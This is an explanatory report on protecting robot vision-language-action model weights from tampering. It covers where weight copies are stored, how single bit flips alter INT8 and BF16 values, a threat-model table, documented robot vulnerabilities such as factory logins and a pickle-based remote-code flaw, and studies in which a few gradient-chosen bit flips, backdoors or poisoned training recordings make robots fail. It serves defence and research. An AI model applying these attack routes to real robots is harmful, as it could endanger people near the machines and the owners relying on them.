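# Protecting the integrity of model weights in robots: threat models and deployment practice

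## What a robot's model weights are and where they are kept

Some robots now move according to the output of a neural network instead of hand-written rules. A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. Training sets the values of the weights, which are then stored in a file of several gigabytes. They encode almost everything the robot has learned, such as what a cup looks like, what "put it in the bowl" means, and when to close the gripper. The surrounding software, which contains little of this learned skill, loads the file, feeds camera images to the network, and passes the results to the motors.

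A robot's model weights have integrity when the weights in use are exactly those the responsible party approved. Anyone who can change the weights can change what the robot does without changing its cameras, instructions or control software. A memory fault or a damaged download can also change the weights by accident. Whoever protects the weights has to know where they are at each moment, and they are in more places than one might expect.

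### From an image and an instruction to a movement

Most of the models covered here are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model trained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot system, reports that most of these starting models have 2 to 4 billion weights, within a full range of 500 million to 7 billion.

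OpenVLA is a convenient example because its developers, at Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions, published its weights and code. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), a single camera image of 224 by 224 pixels goes through two vision encoders, networks that turn each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. A small network called the projector converts those lists into the form that a language model uses for words. The converted patches and the robot's instruction then pass together through Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, which predicts a movement instead of its usual output, the next piece of text.

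How the movement comes out depends on the action head, the last part of the model. There are three families of action head.

The original OpenVLA has a discrete-token head. A token is one entry in a language model's vocabulary, typically a word or part of a word. The developers divided the usual range of each movement dimension into 256 equal steps and assigned these to the 256 tokens that Llama 2 used least, overwriting their old meaning. For every time step, the model outputs seven tokens, one after another: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. This is slow, taking 0.33 seconds per time step on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), according to Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*.

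OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, uses direct regression. A small extra network maps the language model's final internal state to movement values, and training minimises the average absolute difference between those values and the movements in the demonstrations. The model computes movements for eight time steps, called an action chunk, in one pass. In the paper's tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, it produced actions 26 times faster than the original OpenVLA, and average success rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

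π₀, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π₀*, describe a model of 3.3 billion weights, of which about 300 million form a separate "action expert". It starts with random numbers in the shape of 50 future actions. Given the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, the action expert computes a correction *v*, and the program applies a tenth of it:

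new actions = old actions + 0.1 × *v*

After ten rounds, the noise has become a chunk of movements. All ten rounds use the same weights, so one wrong weight in the action expert is used ten times per chunk.

Chunks also matter for integrity because when the weights cause an error in one chunk, the model can't respond to what the robot has done until it computes the next chunk from fresh images. On its 50 Hz robots, Black and colleagues' system carries out 25 actions, or half a second of motion, before it computes a new chunk.

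### The copies of one set of weights

Jetson AI Lab's *OpenPi π₀.₅ on Jetson Thor*, a tutorial for an NVIDIA computer that fits inside a robot, shows how one set of weights gets from cloud storage to a local disk. The weights belong to π₀.₅, a later flow-matching model from Physical Intelligence. The company keeps the published checkpoint (the saved weights of a trained network) in Google cloud storage, in the format used by the machine-learning library JAX. A script downloads it to a cache folder on the local disk, and a copy of the project's README on GitHub shows the same automatic download. The tutorial pins the source code to one revision so that later changes cannot silently break the steps, but the command that fetches the weights gives only a storage path, with no version or checksum.

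Other users get their weights from Hugging Face, a public hub where anyone can upload a model. OpenVLA's developers distribute their weights there, and third parties distribute other people's models. For example, Hugging Face's *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint* is an unofficial conversion of π₀ into the format of PyTorch, another machine-learning library. A similar mirror, Hugging Face's *pi0.5 base*, exists because the publisher offers only the JAX form. Its uploader states that the conversion modified no weights and names the script and code revision used. Users could check this by repeating the conversion and comparing the results, but otherwise they have to trust the uploader.

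Back on the robot's computer, the tutorial's user converts the JAX checkpoint to a PyTorch file and then exports that to ONNX, an exchange format, quantizing the weights along the way. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits to save memory and time; here, most of the computation moves from 16 bits to 8 or 4. A compiler then takes 10 to 30 minutes to turn the result into an "engine" fitted to the particular chip. The engine takes about 49 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 132 for the 16-bit PyTorch version. Finally, the program loads the engine into working memory, which the processor and GPU share on this computer.

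| Copy | Where it sits | Should the bytes differ from the copy before? |
|---|---|---|
| Published checkpoint | Publisher's cloud storage | Starting point |
| Hub copy or mirror | Hugging Face or similar | No, unless the uploader converted it |
| Download | Cache folder on disk | No |
| Fine-tuned version, if any | Owner's training computer | Yes, training changes the values |
| Converted file | Disk | Yes, new layout; the values may also lose precision |
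| Quantized file | Disk | Yes, rounded values |
| Compiled engine | Disk | Yes, rearranged for the chip |
| Loaded weights | Working memory | Possibly at loading, never while the robot runs |

The working memory can be in a separate computer. For their mobile robot, Black and colleagues ran π₀ on a separate computer over Wi-Fi, which added 13 milliseconds to the 73 that the calculation took on board. Hugging Face's *Running openpi models remotely*, a copy of the project's documentation, gives the usual reasons for doing this, which are stronger GPUs and keeping the robot's software separate from the model's. The robot may then hold no weights. The server needs protection instead, and so does the connection, because someone who alters the actions in transit gets much the same result as someone who alters the weights.

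Checking a file that should not have changed is easy in principle. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, shows whether a download matches the original. Conversion and quantization are harder to check because even a legitimate result differs from the original file. The tutorial runs the PyTorch model and the compiled engine on the same input and compares their outputs. The cosine similarity should be about 0.99, where 1 would mean that the two sets of actions point in exactly the same direction. This is a reasonable test of whether the conversion worked but a poor test for tampering, because legitimate conversion already shifts the outputs and a small malicious change could fall within the same tolerance. Someone therefore has to approve each converted file and treat it as the new reference. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of what makes robots of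 this type dependable, calls for the record-keeping this requires, so that people can identify, version and trace model files.

### What one changed bit does

The size of the error in a damaged weight depends on how the computer stores the weight. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a common scheme for storing weights as 8-bit integers (INT8). For each row of a weight matrix, the program divides the largest absolute value by 127 to get the row's scale. It then divides every weight in the row by the scale, rounds the result to a whole number and stores that number in eight bits. To use a weight, the program multiplies the stored number by the scale.

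Suppose a weight is stored as the integer 37 with a scale of 0.002. Its value is then 37 × 0.002 = 0.074. In binary, 37 is 00100101. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to 1 or a 1 to 0, and its effect depends greatly on which bit flips. Flipping the last bit gives 36, and the weight becomes 0.072, which hardly matters. The first bit is the sign bit, which counts for −128 in two's complement, the usual encoding of negative numbers. Flipping it gives 37 − 128 = −91, and the weight becomes −0.182.

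A single flip in this row can change a weight by at most 128 times the scale, here 0.256, and the result always lies between −0.256 and 0.254. As Gao and colleagues point out, an INT8 flip can never directly produce infinity or "not a number", the error value that computers return for meaningless arithmetic. But this means the damaged weight looks like any other weight in its row, so a check for absurd values would miss it.

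BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format in which many of these models run, behaves differently. It has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits, and a normal number has the size

(1 + fraction/128) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The nearest BF16 value to 0.074 has a fraction field of 24 and an exponent field of 123, which encode 1.1875 × 2^−4, or about 0.0742. Flipping the last fraction bit changes it to 0.0747. Flipping the top exponent bit, which is worth 128 and is 0 here, raises the exponent field to 251 and multiplies the weight by 2^128, to roughly 2.5 × 10^37. A number that large can dominate any calculation that uses it, and later steps may well produce infinity or an error value. A check for implausible values would help against this flip but not against a flipped sign bit, because −0.0742 is an ordinary value for a weight.

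A robot's movements also depend on numbers other than the weights. One INT8 scale applies to a whole row of weights, so changing it would change every weight in that row; Gao and colleagues assume that the scales stay intact. Normalization statistics, which relate the model's internal units to real movements, are kept in separate small files. The π₀.₅ mirror has two extra files of this type, of 2,049 and 3,464 bytes. Neither contains any weights, but a wrong file of this type could make correct weights produce wrong movements, and a protection scheme that covers only the large weights file leaves it unprotected.

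### Integrity, confidentiality and the claim of a security boundary

Confidentiality means that nobody has copied the weights without permission. It is separate from integrity, and either can fail without the other. A thief who copies a company's weights does not change how its robots work. Anyone can download OpenVLA's weights, so they are not confidential, but a warehouse that runs them still needs to know that its own copy is unaltered. Openness arguably makes this need greater, because an attacker can study the same weights at leisure.

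Weight integrity is also separate from quality, meaning how well the approved model performs. OpenVLA's developers say that it typically succeeds in fewer than 90% of attempts on the tasks they tested, even with authentic weights. They also ran 80 trials each of a 16-bit and an 8-bit version on a real arm. The 16-bit version succeeded in 71.3% of trials and the 8-bit version in 58.1%, though nobody had tampered with either. The developers attribute the difference to speed, because the 8-bit version managed only 1.2 commands a second on their GPU, while the arm's training data assumed five. Its predictions on recorded data were about as accurate as the 16-bit version's. Poor performance is thus weak evidence of altered weights. Intact weights can also produce harmful behaviour. If the responsible party unknowingly approves a model with a backdoor, a change that leaves it behaving normally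 until a chosen trigger appears, the robot that runs it still has perfect weight integrity.

A security boundary, such as the login screen of a shared computer, separates parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The system must control what crosses the boundary because crossing it confers power. Gao and colleagues claim in their abstract that weight integrity is a security boundary for "embodied foundation models", meaning large pre-trained models that control a physical body. If they are right, a robot's builder should treat write access to the weights as seriously as access to the motor controls, and should not treat a corrupted weight as a routine hardware fault.

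The claim holds only if altered weights do serious damage and someone who should not be able to alter them has a way to do so. Gao and colleagues mainly provide evidence of damage, since flipping a few well-chosen bits stopped some of their simulated robots from completing any task. They assumed that the attacker knows the stored weights and that the computer lacks effective error-correcting code (ECC), the extra stored bits that let memory detect and repair a limited number of flips. They flipped the bits in software and did not test physical methods such as Rowhammer, which disturbs memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Whether the claim holds for a particular robot therefore depends on who can reach which copies of its weights.

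## Working out who could change the weights

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they would gain. For weights, it starts from the list of copies and records everyone and everything that can write to each one. That includes those with a good reason to, such as the contractor who fine-tunes the model, the account that uploads updates, the technician with a USB cable and the other programs on the robot's computer.

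Suppose a warehouse runs twenty robot arms on a version of OpenVLA that a contractor has fine-tuned. The contractor uploads the weights file to a storage account, and each arm's computer downloads it. The contractor's staff can change the file before the warehouse approves it. Anyone with the storage password can change it for all twenty arms, while someone who logs in to one arm's computer can change only that arm's copy. The storage password therefore needs more protection than the login for any one arm, which is easy to miss if the threat model has only one entry for "hacker alters weights".

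Knowing the weights is also different from being able to change them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, sort attackers by their access. A "black-box" attacker can only give the robot inputs and watch what it does. A "white-box" attacker has the weights, the training data or the model's internal calculations. A "system-level" attacker may also reach network links, passwords and cloud services. A white-box attacker may still be unable to change the warehouse's copy of the weights, and an attacker whose program disturbs memory might damage weights the program cannot read. That attacker would have to learn which bits matter from another source, such as a published copy of the model.

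The timing of a change determines which controls can detect it. Suppose the warehouse computes a hash when it approves the file, and each arm checks its own copy against that hash before loading it. This check detects any change between approval and loading, but not a backdoor the contractor put in before approval or a bit that flips in working memory an hour after loading.

| Source of change | Copy it reaches | Knowledge it needs | Likely aim | Control that stops it |
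|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier or fine-tuner | Published checkpoint or fine-tuned version, before approval | How to train the model, or control of some training data | A backdoor for later use; sometimes no aim, only careless data | Choice of supplier, records of training data, tests before approval |
| Hub or update channel | Hub copy, download, update file | Training skill for a backdoor; almost none for crude damage | Reaching many robots through one file | Approver's signature or hash, checked on the robot |
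| Network intruder with administrator rights | Every copy on that computer, on disk and in memory | Little beforehand, since the intruder can read the weights on the spot | Lasting control, sabotage, extortion | Closing the way in; start-up checks the intruder can't switch off |
| Untrusted program on the same computer | Loaded weights | Where the weights sit in memory and which bits matter | Making the robot fail without administrator rights | Keeping such programs off the computer, isolation, ECC |
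| Person with the robot in hand | Files in the robot's storage | Some hardware skill and the file format | Sabotage, or planting a change before resale or return | Secure boot, locked service ports, encrypted storage |
| Chance faults | Any copy | None | None | Hash at loading, ECC, repeated checks while the robot runs |

The entries under "control" are starting points. Tests before approval, for instance, may miss a well-made backdoor.

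Attackers can also move from one row to another. Someone who has a single robot may find a password in its storage that gives access to the update channel for the whole fleet. The threat model should therefore list the secrets each robot holds, as well as the weights, and note which secrets work on other robots.

The table has no row for insiders because they fit into the existing ones. An employee with the storage password belongs in the row for the update channel, and a technician belongs in the row for people with physical access to the robot. The owner may belong there too. A company that rents out robots may need to protect the weights from a customer who wants to remove a speed limit the model has learned.

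### What is different about a robot

Most of the entries in the table also apply to a chatbot on a server. Servers get their weights from suppliers and hubs, often run programs from several customers side by side, and suffer memory faults. Someone responsible for a robot can therefore borrow a lot from ordinary server security. Robots differ mainly in what happens after the weights have changed and in who can physically access the computer.

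A chatbot's wrong answer usually does physical harm only if a person or another program acts on it, but a robot turns its own wrong output into movement, perhaps next to somebody's hand. Liu, Guo and colleagues note that many attacks that succeed in changing a model's text still fail physically, because the robot can't reach the target or a collision limit stops it. They recommend counting how often the robot's plan turns to the attacker's goal separately from how often the robot achieves that goal. If altered weights produced the wrong plan in 80 of 100 attempts and the wrong result in 20, quoting only the first figure would overstate the danger fourfold.

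Errors also feed back to the robot through its surroundings. A slightly wrong movement changes what the camera sees, and the model computes its next movement from that picture, so the error may grow. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same growth in robots that predict the results of their actions before they act, where a small error can compound in the predicted sequence as well as in the real one.

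This difference is partly one of degree, because a language model also reads back its own output as it writes, so one wrong word can mislead the rest of the answer. Feedback can also help a robot. If altered weights push its hand a few millimetres to the left in each action chunk, new images show the hand in the wrong place, and a model that is otherwise sound may correct it. But some errors, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone. Finding out whether the effect of a given alteration grows or fades requires tests in which the robot sees the results of its own actions, not just comparisons of single outputs.

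Robots also work to deadlines. A chatbot's operator can accept a slower answer in return for a more thorough check, but a robot that is late with its next movement may already be doing something wrong. At 16 bits each, π₀'s weights take up 6.6 GB, so rereading all of them in the half second between chunks would require more than 13 GB a second, on top of what the model itself has to read.

Robots probably differ most from data centres in who can physically reach the computer. A data centre has locked doors and a list of people who may enter, while a robot may stand overnight in a shop, a hospital corridor or a customer's garage, and its owner may resell it. Anyone planning protection for such a robot has to assume that a stranger will at some point be alone with it and able to connect a cable to its computer.

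Sharing one weights file is a risk for online models as well as robot fleets, and online models often have far more users. Recalling a bad file takes longer for a fleet, because each robot may hold its own copy and some may be switched off or out of network range, whereas the operator of an online model can replace the copies on its own servers. The fleet's operator therefore needs a record of which robot has which version.

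Finally, switching a robot off may itself do harm. An online service can return an error message, but a walking robot that loses power may fall, and an arm may drop something heavy on a person. An attacker may also want the robot to stop. Liu, Guo and colleagues include attacks that freeze a robot's movements or make it refuse to continue, and they argue that losing a robot at a critical moment can matter as much as a dangerous movement. If an owner sets the robot to cut its power whenever an integrity check fails, anyone who can corrupt one byte of the weight file can stop the robot.

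### Documented ways in

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rows for an intruder with administrator rights and a person with the robot in hand describe realistic threats to a consumer product. The researchers found ten vulnerabilities, which they call the "Ten Sins", in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot popular with universities, start-ups and hobbyists because it costs relatively little. Two of the vulnerabilities would let an attacker write to the robot's stored files.

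One is the Go2's remote login, which accepts a factory user name and password that the owner never has to change. Anyone on the same local network can use them to log in and get a full command line. Huang and colleagues say an attacker could then alter control programs, disable safety functions or replace the system software.

The other is a service mode on the main board, which lets someone with a USB cable read every section of the board's storage without a password. Huang and colleagues did this, and they report that the mode also permits writing. The board doesn't enforce secure boot, so it would start up from whatever an attacker had written to its storage, and the owner would have no reliable way to tell.

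Neither route leads to the weights on every Go2. The main board uses a Rockchip processor, but heavier AI work can run on a separate NVIDIA computer inside the same body. Huang and colleagues did not trace where the weights of any learned model are stored. If the weights are on the NVIDIA computer, an attacker who has gained access to the main board still has to get into that computer. An owner can check where a particular robot stores its weights by finding the file that contains them.

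Most of the other eight flaws concern accounts, commands, network traffic or what the robot will say in conversation. In the most instructive one, the Go2's phone app encrypts the Bluetooth messages that set up the robot, including the Wi-Fi password, with the same key for every robot and every copy of the app. Someone who extracts the key once can decrypt the set-up messages of any Go2 within radio range. That may reveal the Wi-Fi password, which would let them join the network where the factory login works, so two flaws that look minor separately could together give an attacker administrator rights.

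In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published findings, under the name UniPwn, that showed a similar weakness in other Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. The robots' Bluetooth set-up also relied on a shared key, and a further flaw in it gave administrator rights to an attacker within radio range. According to the researchers, a compromised robot could then attack others nearby. The warehouse's rule of thumb, that a login on one arm endangers only that arm, therefore doesn't hold for robots like these.

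LeRobot is a different case because the flaw is in software that people install on many kinds of robot. LeRobot is Hugging Face's open-source package for training and running robot models, and it had nearly 24,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, when The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw in April 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-25874, affects the part of LeRobot that lets a robot's model run on another computer, called the policy server.

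According to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, the server and the robot exchange data without encrypting it or checking who is at the other end. Both then unpack the data with pickle, a Python format that can carry instructions as well as data. An attacker who can reach either computer over the network can therefore run code on it. OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. The attacker needs no password and no action by the user.

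For weight integrity, this is close to the worst place for such a flaw. The policy server holds the model in memory, and code running inside that program could in principle change the weights there without administrator rights. A hash check at loading would not detect the change. Installations that don't use the policy server are not exposed in this way.

The flaw affects versions up to 0.5.1, and OSV lists nine affected releases from 0.3.2 onwards. It is unconfirmed whether Hugging Face has since fixed it. NVD's wording, "through 0.5.1", dates from 23 April 2026, before version 0.6.0 existed, so it can't show that 0.6.0 is safe. The OSV entry, last modified on 16 July, lists no fixed version, but its data come from the same catalogue record and may be out of date. Hugging Face's release announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), dated 7 July, mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this flaw.

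The same announcement tells users who still need GR00T N1.5, an older NVIDIA robot model, to stay on version 0.5.1. That version is on the affected list, so some owners have a practical reason to keep running vulnerable code. Until owners confirm that the code they run has been fixed, they should restrict access to the policy server and assume that anyone who can reach it can take it over.

Huang and colleagues, the UniPwn researchers and the LeRobot records describe access that would have been enough to alter weights on some robots. None reports that anyone altered weights, so this is evidence only of opportunity.

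### Whether an intruder needs the weights at all

An obvious objection to worrying about weights in cases like these is that an intruder with administrator rights can command the motors directly, and so has little reason to bother with billions of numbers whose effect is hard to predict.

The Go2 supports the objection. Huang and colleagues found that its phone app accepts movement commands from any other program on the phone and passes them to the robot without checking the sender. The commands also have a simple, predictable format. An attacker with a malicious app on the phone can therefore send commands without administrator rights on the robot or access to its weights. Altering the weights would be needlessly laborious for someone who wants to make one robot do one harmful thing quickly.

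Altered weights persist until someone replaces the file, whereas forged commands stop when the owner closes the connection and changes the password. Altered system software persists too, and Huang and colleagues list lasting backdoors of that kind among the consequences of both the factory login and the USB mode. The weights are therefore a better place to hide a change only if the owner's clean-up covers the software and skips the model. That seems quite likely in practice, because the weights often arrive separately from the software, as in the π₀.₅ tutorial, and an owner who reinstalls everything else may well keep a file of several gigabytes to avoid downloading it again.

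Altered weights may also be harder to notice than an added program that sends its own motor commands. An administrator who looks may find the added program or its network traffic, but with altered weights, the approved program sends the commands by the usual route. People may also attribute the robot's mistakes to the model's ordinary limitations, since a model with authentic weights makes mistakes too. A backdoor would hide the change further. These advantages depend on nobody checking the file. Checking a copy against the approved hash on a clean computer reveals even a single changed bit, whereas hidden software can be much harder to find. The risk of concealment is therefore a good reason to check weights, since a simple check removes most of the attacker's advantage.

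Administrator rights on one robot normally give an intruder only that robot's copy of the weights. Changing the weights on other robots normally requires access to the storage account or the training computer, but training on data from deployed robots may provide another route. With LeRobot 0.6.0, a robot can record continuously and upload the recordings to the Hub as it works. In another mode, a person takes over whenever the robot goes wrong, and the corrections are used in the next round of fine-tuning. Hugging Face presents this cycle of deploying, correcting and retraining as the normal way to improve a robot. An intruder on one robot could upload bad recordings, and the next approved weights might carry their effect to every robot in the fleet. This route is indirect and its results would be uncertain, but a threat model should list anyone who can add training data among those who can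 influence the weights.

The objection doesn't apply to attackers who can reach only the file. Someone who uploads an altered conversion to a public hub, someone who has stolen the password to a storage account, and a supplier who sold a model a year ago all lack a connection to any robot's motors. The loaded weights may also be one of the few useful targets for a program that can disturb memory but lacks administrator rights. To affect a robot, these attackers have to alter the weights or other files and memory they can reach.

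So the objection holds for one row of the table, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest. On a Go2 in the state Huang and colleagues found it, signing the weights would be a poor place to start, because an intruder could ignore the model or switch off the check. The owner should deal with the factory login and the service port first. The order is different for a company that keeps its robots' computers well locked down but downloads its models from a public hub, because the unchecked file may be the easiest way in.

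### How much of the research concerns weights

Researchers have paid little attention to weights that change after a robot goes into service. Liu, Guo and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026 and sorted them by twelve "attack surfaces", the places where an attacker can first get in. The figures below cover five of the twelve and overlap because a record can count under several surfaces.

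| Attack surface | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action commands, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Robot middleware, networks and cloud services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control and stopping | 5 | 18 |

Weights come under "model, data and supply chain", but the 16 attacks there are a narrow selection. Fourteen concern backdoors, and one of those works through poisoned examples in the model's input, without changing the weights. Of the other two, one reveals which data a model was trained on, and one steals security keys from ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. None of the 58 attacks alters the stored weights of a robot already in use, and the 58 do not include Gao and colleagues' bit-flip paper. The classification contributes to this gap because it limits the supply-chain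 surface to attacks before deployment and has no surface for weights altered later.

The 12 defences have even less to do with weight integrity. Most train, merge or adjust models to make them safer or more robust. Three look for signs of a backdoor in the model's behaviour or check the structure of its output. None compares the stored weights with an approved version, although Liu, Guo and colleagues list weight integrity among the stronger guarantees needed to defend against backdoors.

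Many of the 46 defences at the action stage could still be useful. A check that stops an arm from moving too fast works the same way whether the bad command came from a misleading image or a changed weight, as long as the check doesn't rely on the altered model.

Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that these counts measure researchers' attention, not the likelihood of attack, and point out that attacks on images and actions are relatively easy to measure. Hash checks, signing, secure boot and ECC also come from general computer security, so a collection of papers about robots run by learned models would mostly miss them. Owners can use these methods without waiting for robotics researchers to study them, but no paper in the collection tests how well they protect a robot's weights or how much time they take on a robot's computer.

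## Measuring how few changed bits make a robot fail

Gao and colleagues base their claim about a security boundary on experiments in which they flipped a few bits in a robot model and counted how often the robot still did its job. Their August 2026 paper is a preprint, and few other papers have measured the same thing.

This kind of measurement predates robot models. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 13 chosen bits out of 93 million in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and its accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. For language models, *SBFA* (2025) later reported that flipping a single chosen bit is often enough to make the model fail.

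A classifier answers once, but a robot's errors change what its camera sees and so affect its later actions, perhaps two hundred times in one task. We therefore can't predict from the classifier results how well a robot with damaged weights will perform.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

Gao and colleagues assume a strong attacker who has full knowledge of an INT8 model and a few camera images from the robot's task. The model is stored in memory without effective ECC, and flipped bits stay flipped. The attacker can flip at most one bit in each weight and can't alter the training, the robot's inputs or the quantization scales.

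Full knowledge of the model is a realistic assumption for a robot that runs a published model unchanged, but less so if the owner has fine-tuned the model privately. Gao and colleagues chose the bit flips separately for each model they attacked, and they don't report whether flips chosen on a public model would still work on a privately fine-tuned version.

A model with 7 billion INT8 weights has 56 billion bits, far too many to test every combination. Gao and colleagues therefore use a gradient, which estimates for all the weights at once how much the robot's action would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradients are used in training to improve a model, but they can also be used to find the weights whose alteration would do the most damage.

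The estimate is rough because a single flip can change a weight by a large amount and flips affect one another. The counts below are therefore numbers of flips that were enough to cause failure, and a better search might find a smaller number. In the paper, for example, the flow-matching model π₀ failed completely only after about 1,000 flips with one search goal but after about 100 with another.

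The paper measures damage in two ways. The open-loop measure compares the actions that the altered and unaltered models produce from the same recorded images. The closed-loop success rate is the share of complete task attempts that succeed when each action affects what the robot sees next. An open-loop test is much easier to run but leaves out this feedback.

### Results for the three action heads

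The simulated robots performed tasks from LIBERO, which groups them into suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The table gives the smallest reported number of chosen bit flips that stopped, or nearly stopped, each model.

| Model and action head | Suite | Success, unaltered | Chosen flips | Success, altered (95% interval) | Success after random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, discrete tokens | Spatial | 88% | 3 | 0 of 50 (0–7.1%) | 80% after 300 |
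| OpenVLA, discrete tokens | Object | 80% | 5 | 0 of 30 (0–11.6%) | Not reported |
| OpenVLA, discrete tokens | Goal | 83.3% | 2 | 0 of 30 (0–11.6%) | Not reported |
| OpenVLA, discrete tokens | Long | 50% | 1 | 0 of 30 (0–11.6%) | Not reported |
| π₀, flow matching | Spatial | 70% | About 100 | 0 of 30 (0–11.6%) | Close to unaltered after 300 |
| π₀, flow matching | Object | 86.7% | 100 | 1 of 30 (0.1–17.2%) | 70% after 100 |
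| π₀.₅, flow matching | Spatial | 93.3% | 300 | 0 of 30 (0–11.6%) | 96.7% after 300 |

The intervals account for chance variation between attempts. Zero successes in 50, for example, is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.1%. An owner can't use the intervals to predict results for a different robot, because they don't cover the choice of model or tasks.

OpenVLA-OFT, the direct-regression variant, was at least as fragile as the original. Gao and colleagues report that flipping one chosen bit in its small action head made it fail in closed loop, but they do not give a trial count for this result. In open loop, three flips changed its action by 0.83, slightly more than its usual action size of 0.80.

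The random flips are a control, separating the effect of choosing particular bits from the effect of changing any bits at all. OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial fell from 88% to 80% after 300 random flips, but it averaged 90% over five different random draws, so the drop was probably chance. The damage came from the choice of bits, as it did with the classifiers.

The flow-matching models declined more gradually. π₀.₅ succeeded 28 times in 30 when unaltered, 20 times after 30 chosen bit flips, 9 times after 100 and 0 times after 300. The figure of about 100 for π₀ is also approximate. When Gao and colleagues repeated the attack with five variants of the search, π₀ succeeded between 2 and 8 times in 30 after 100 flips, compared with 18 times when unaltered.

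Storing the weights in four bits instead of eight (INT4) did not make the models more resistant to bit flips. With one scale per row of weights, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.7% to 46.7% after one chosen flip and to zero after two. π₀ still took about 100 flips to fail when each small group of weights had its own scale. With one scale per row, π₀ succeeded in only 10% of attempts even with no bits flipped, so Gao and colleagues left that version out of the comparison.

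They also tried a different simulator, SimplerEnv, with a different robot and the base version of OpenVLA. On a task of moving one object near another, success fell from 58.3% to 12.5% after three chosen bit flips, 4.2% after five and zero after ten, while 300 random flips left it at 41.7%. Each figure comes from 24 attempts. On a second task, picking up a drinks can, three chosen flips reduced success from 20.8% to zero. This is weaker evidence, since 20.8% is only five successes. Still, the result on the first task makes it unlikely that the fragility is specific to LIBERO.

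### How a wrong movement at each step ends in total failure

Flipping three chosen bits changed OpenVLA's action by an average of 0.105 per step on recorded images. Gao and colleagues call this a modest deviation and attribute the total failure to errors that build up over a task of about 200 steps.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the altered weights add the same error *d* at every step, and that after seeing the result, the robot leaves a fraction *a* of its accumulated error uncorrected:

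new error = *a* × old error + *d*

With *d* = 0.105 and *a* = 0.8, the robot corrects a fifth of its error at each step, and the total error levels off at 0.105 / (1 − 0.8), or about 0.5. If it corrects nothing (*a* = 1), the error reaches 200 × 0.105 = 21 after 200 steps. If each error makes the next one slightly worse (*a* = 1.02), the formula gives about 270 after the same number of steps, though a real arm would hit a limit or knock the object off the table long before that. Whether a given error per step is tolerable therefore depends on how well the robot corrects itself.

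An altered robot is likely to correct itself badly, because the same damaged weights compute the corrections. All robots that learn by copying demonstrations, as VLA models do, have a second problem. Once the arm has strayed, the camera shows scenes that were rare or absent in the demonstrations, so the model has learned little about how to respond. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), researchers have known since 1988 that errors accumulate this way. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control systems that look harmless. Both papers study imperfect learning rather than altered weights, but in either case an error changes the next camera image, which affects the next action.

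Build-up may be only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues put the usual size of this model's actions at 0.169, so a deviation of 0.105 is about 62% of a normal command. A robot whose every movement is wrong by that much might fail fairly quickly without any build-up. The result on LIBERO-Long, the suite with the longest tasks, fits the build-up account because one flip was enough there. But the unaltered model succeeded in only half of its attempts on that suite, so there were fewer successes to eliminate. Restoring the correct weights partway through each attempt could help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include such an experiment.

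The open-loop change in a model's action is a poor predictor of closed-loop failure. Three chosen bit flips moved π₀'s action by 0.363, or 57% of its usual size, which is close to OpenVLA's 62%. Yet π₀ kept roughly half its successes after 30 flips.

### Why flow-matching models resist longer

Making the flow-matching models fail took 20 to 300 times as many bit flips as making discrete OpenVLA fail. This may be because flow matching refines an action over ten rounds, so later rounds can reduce an error made in an earlier one.

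Gao and colleagues tested for this smoothing by slightly changing the random noise from which refinement starts. The final action changed 0.16 to 0.38 times as much as the noise for π₀, and 0.04 to 0.22 times as much for π₀.₅. Refinement evidently dampens differences in the starting noise.

A damaged weight is a different kind of disturbance, because it adds an error in every round that uses it, including the last one, which no later round can smooth. In an appendix, Gao and colleagues derive how much damping would help if every round pulled neighbouring action sequences together at a rate of at least *μ*. The limit on the final error would then shrink by the factor

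*C* = (1 − e^(−*μ*)) / *μ*

They say that they have not verified this condition and don't use the formula to predict flip counts, but it is still useful for a rough check. If we take the strongest damping they measured, 0.04, to be e^(−*μ*), then *μ* is about 3.2 and *C* about 0.3, which would raise the required number of flips roughly threefold. That is far less than twentyfold, so either the damping works differently from the formula or something else accounts for most of the gap.

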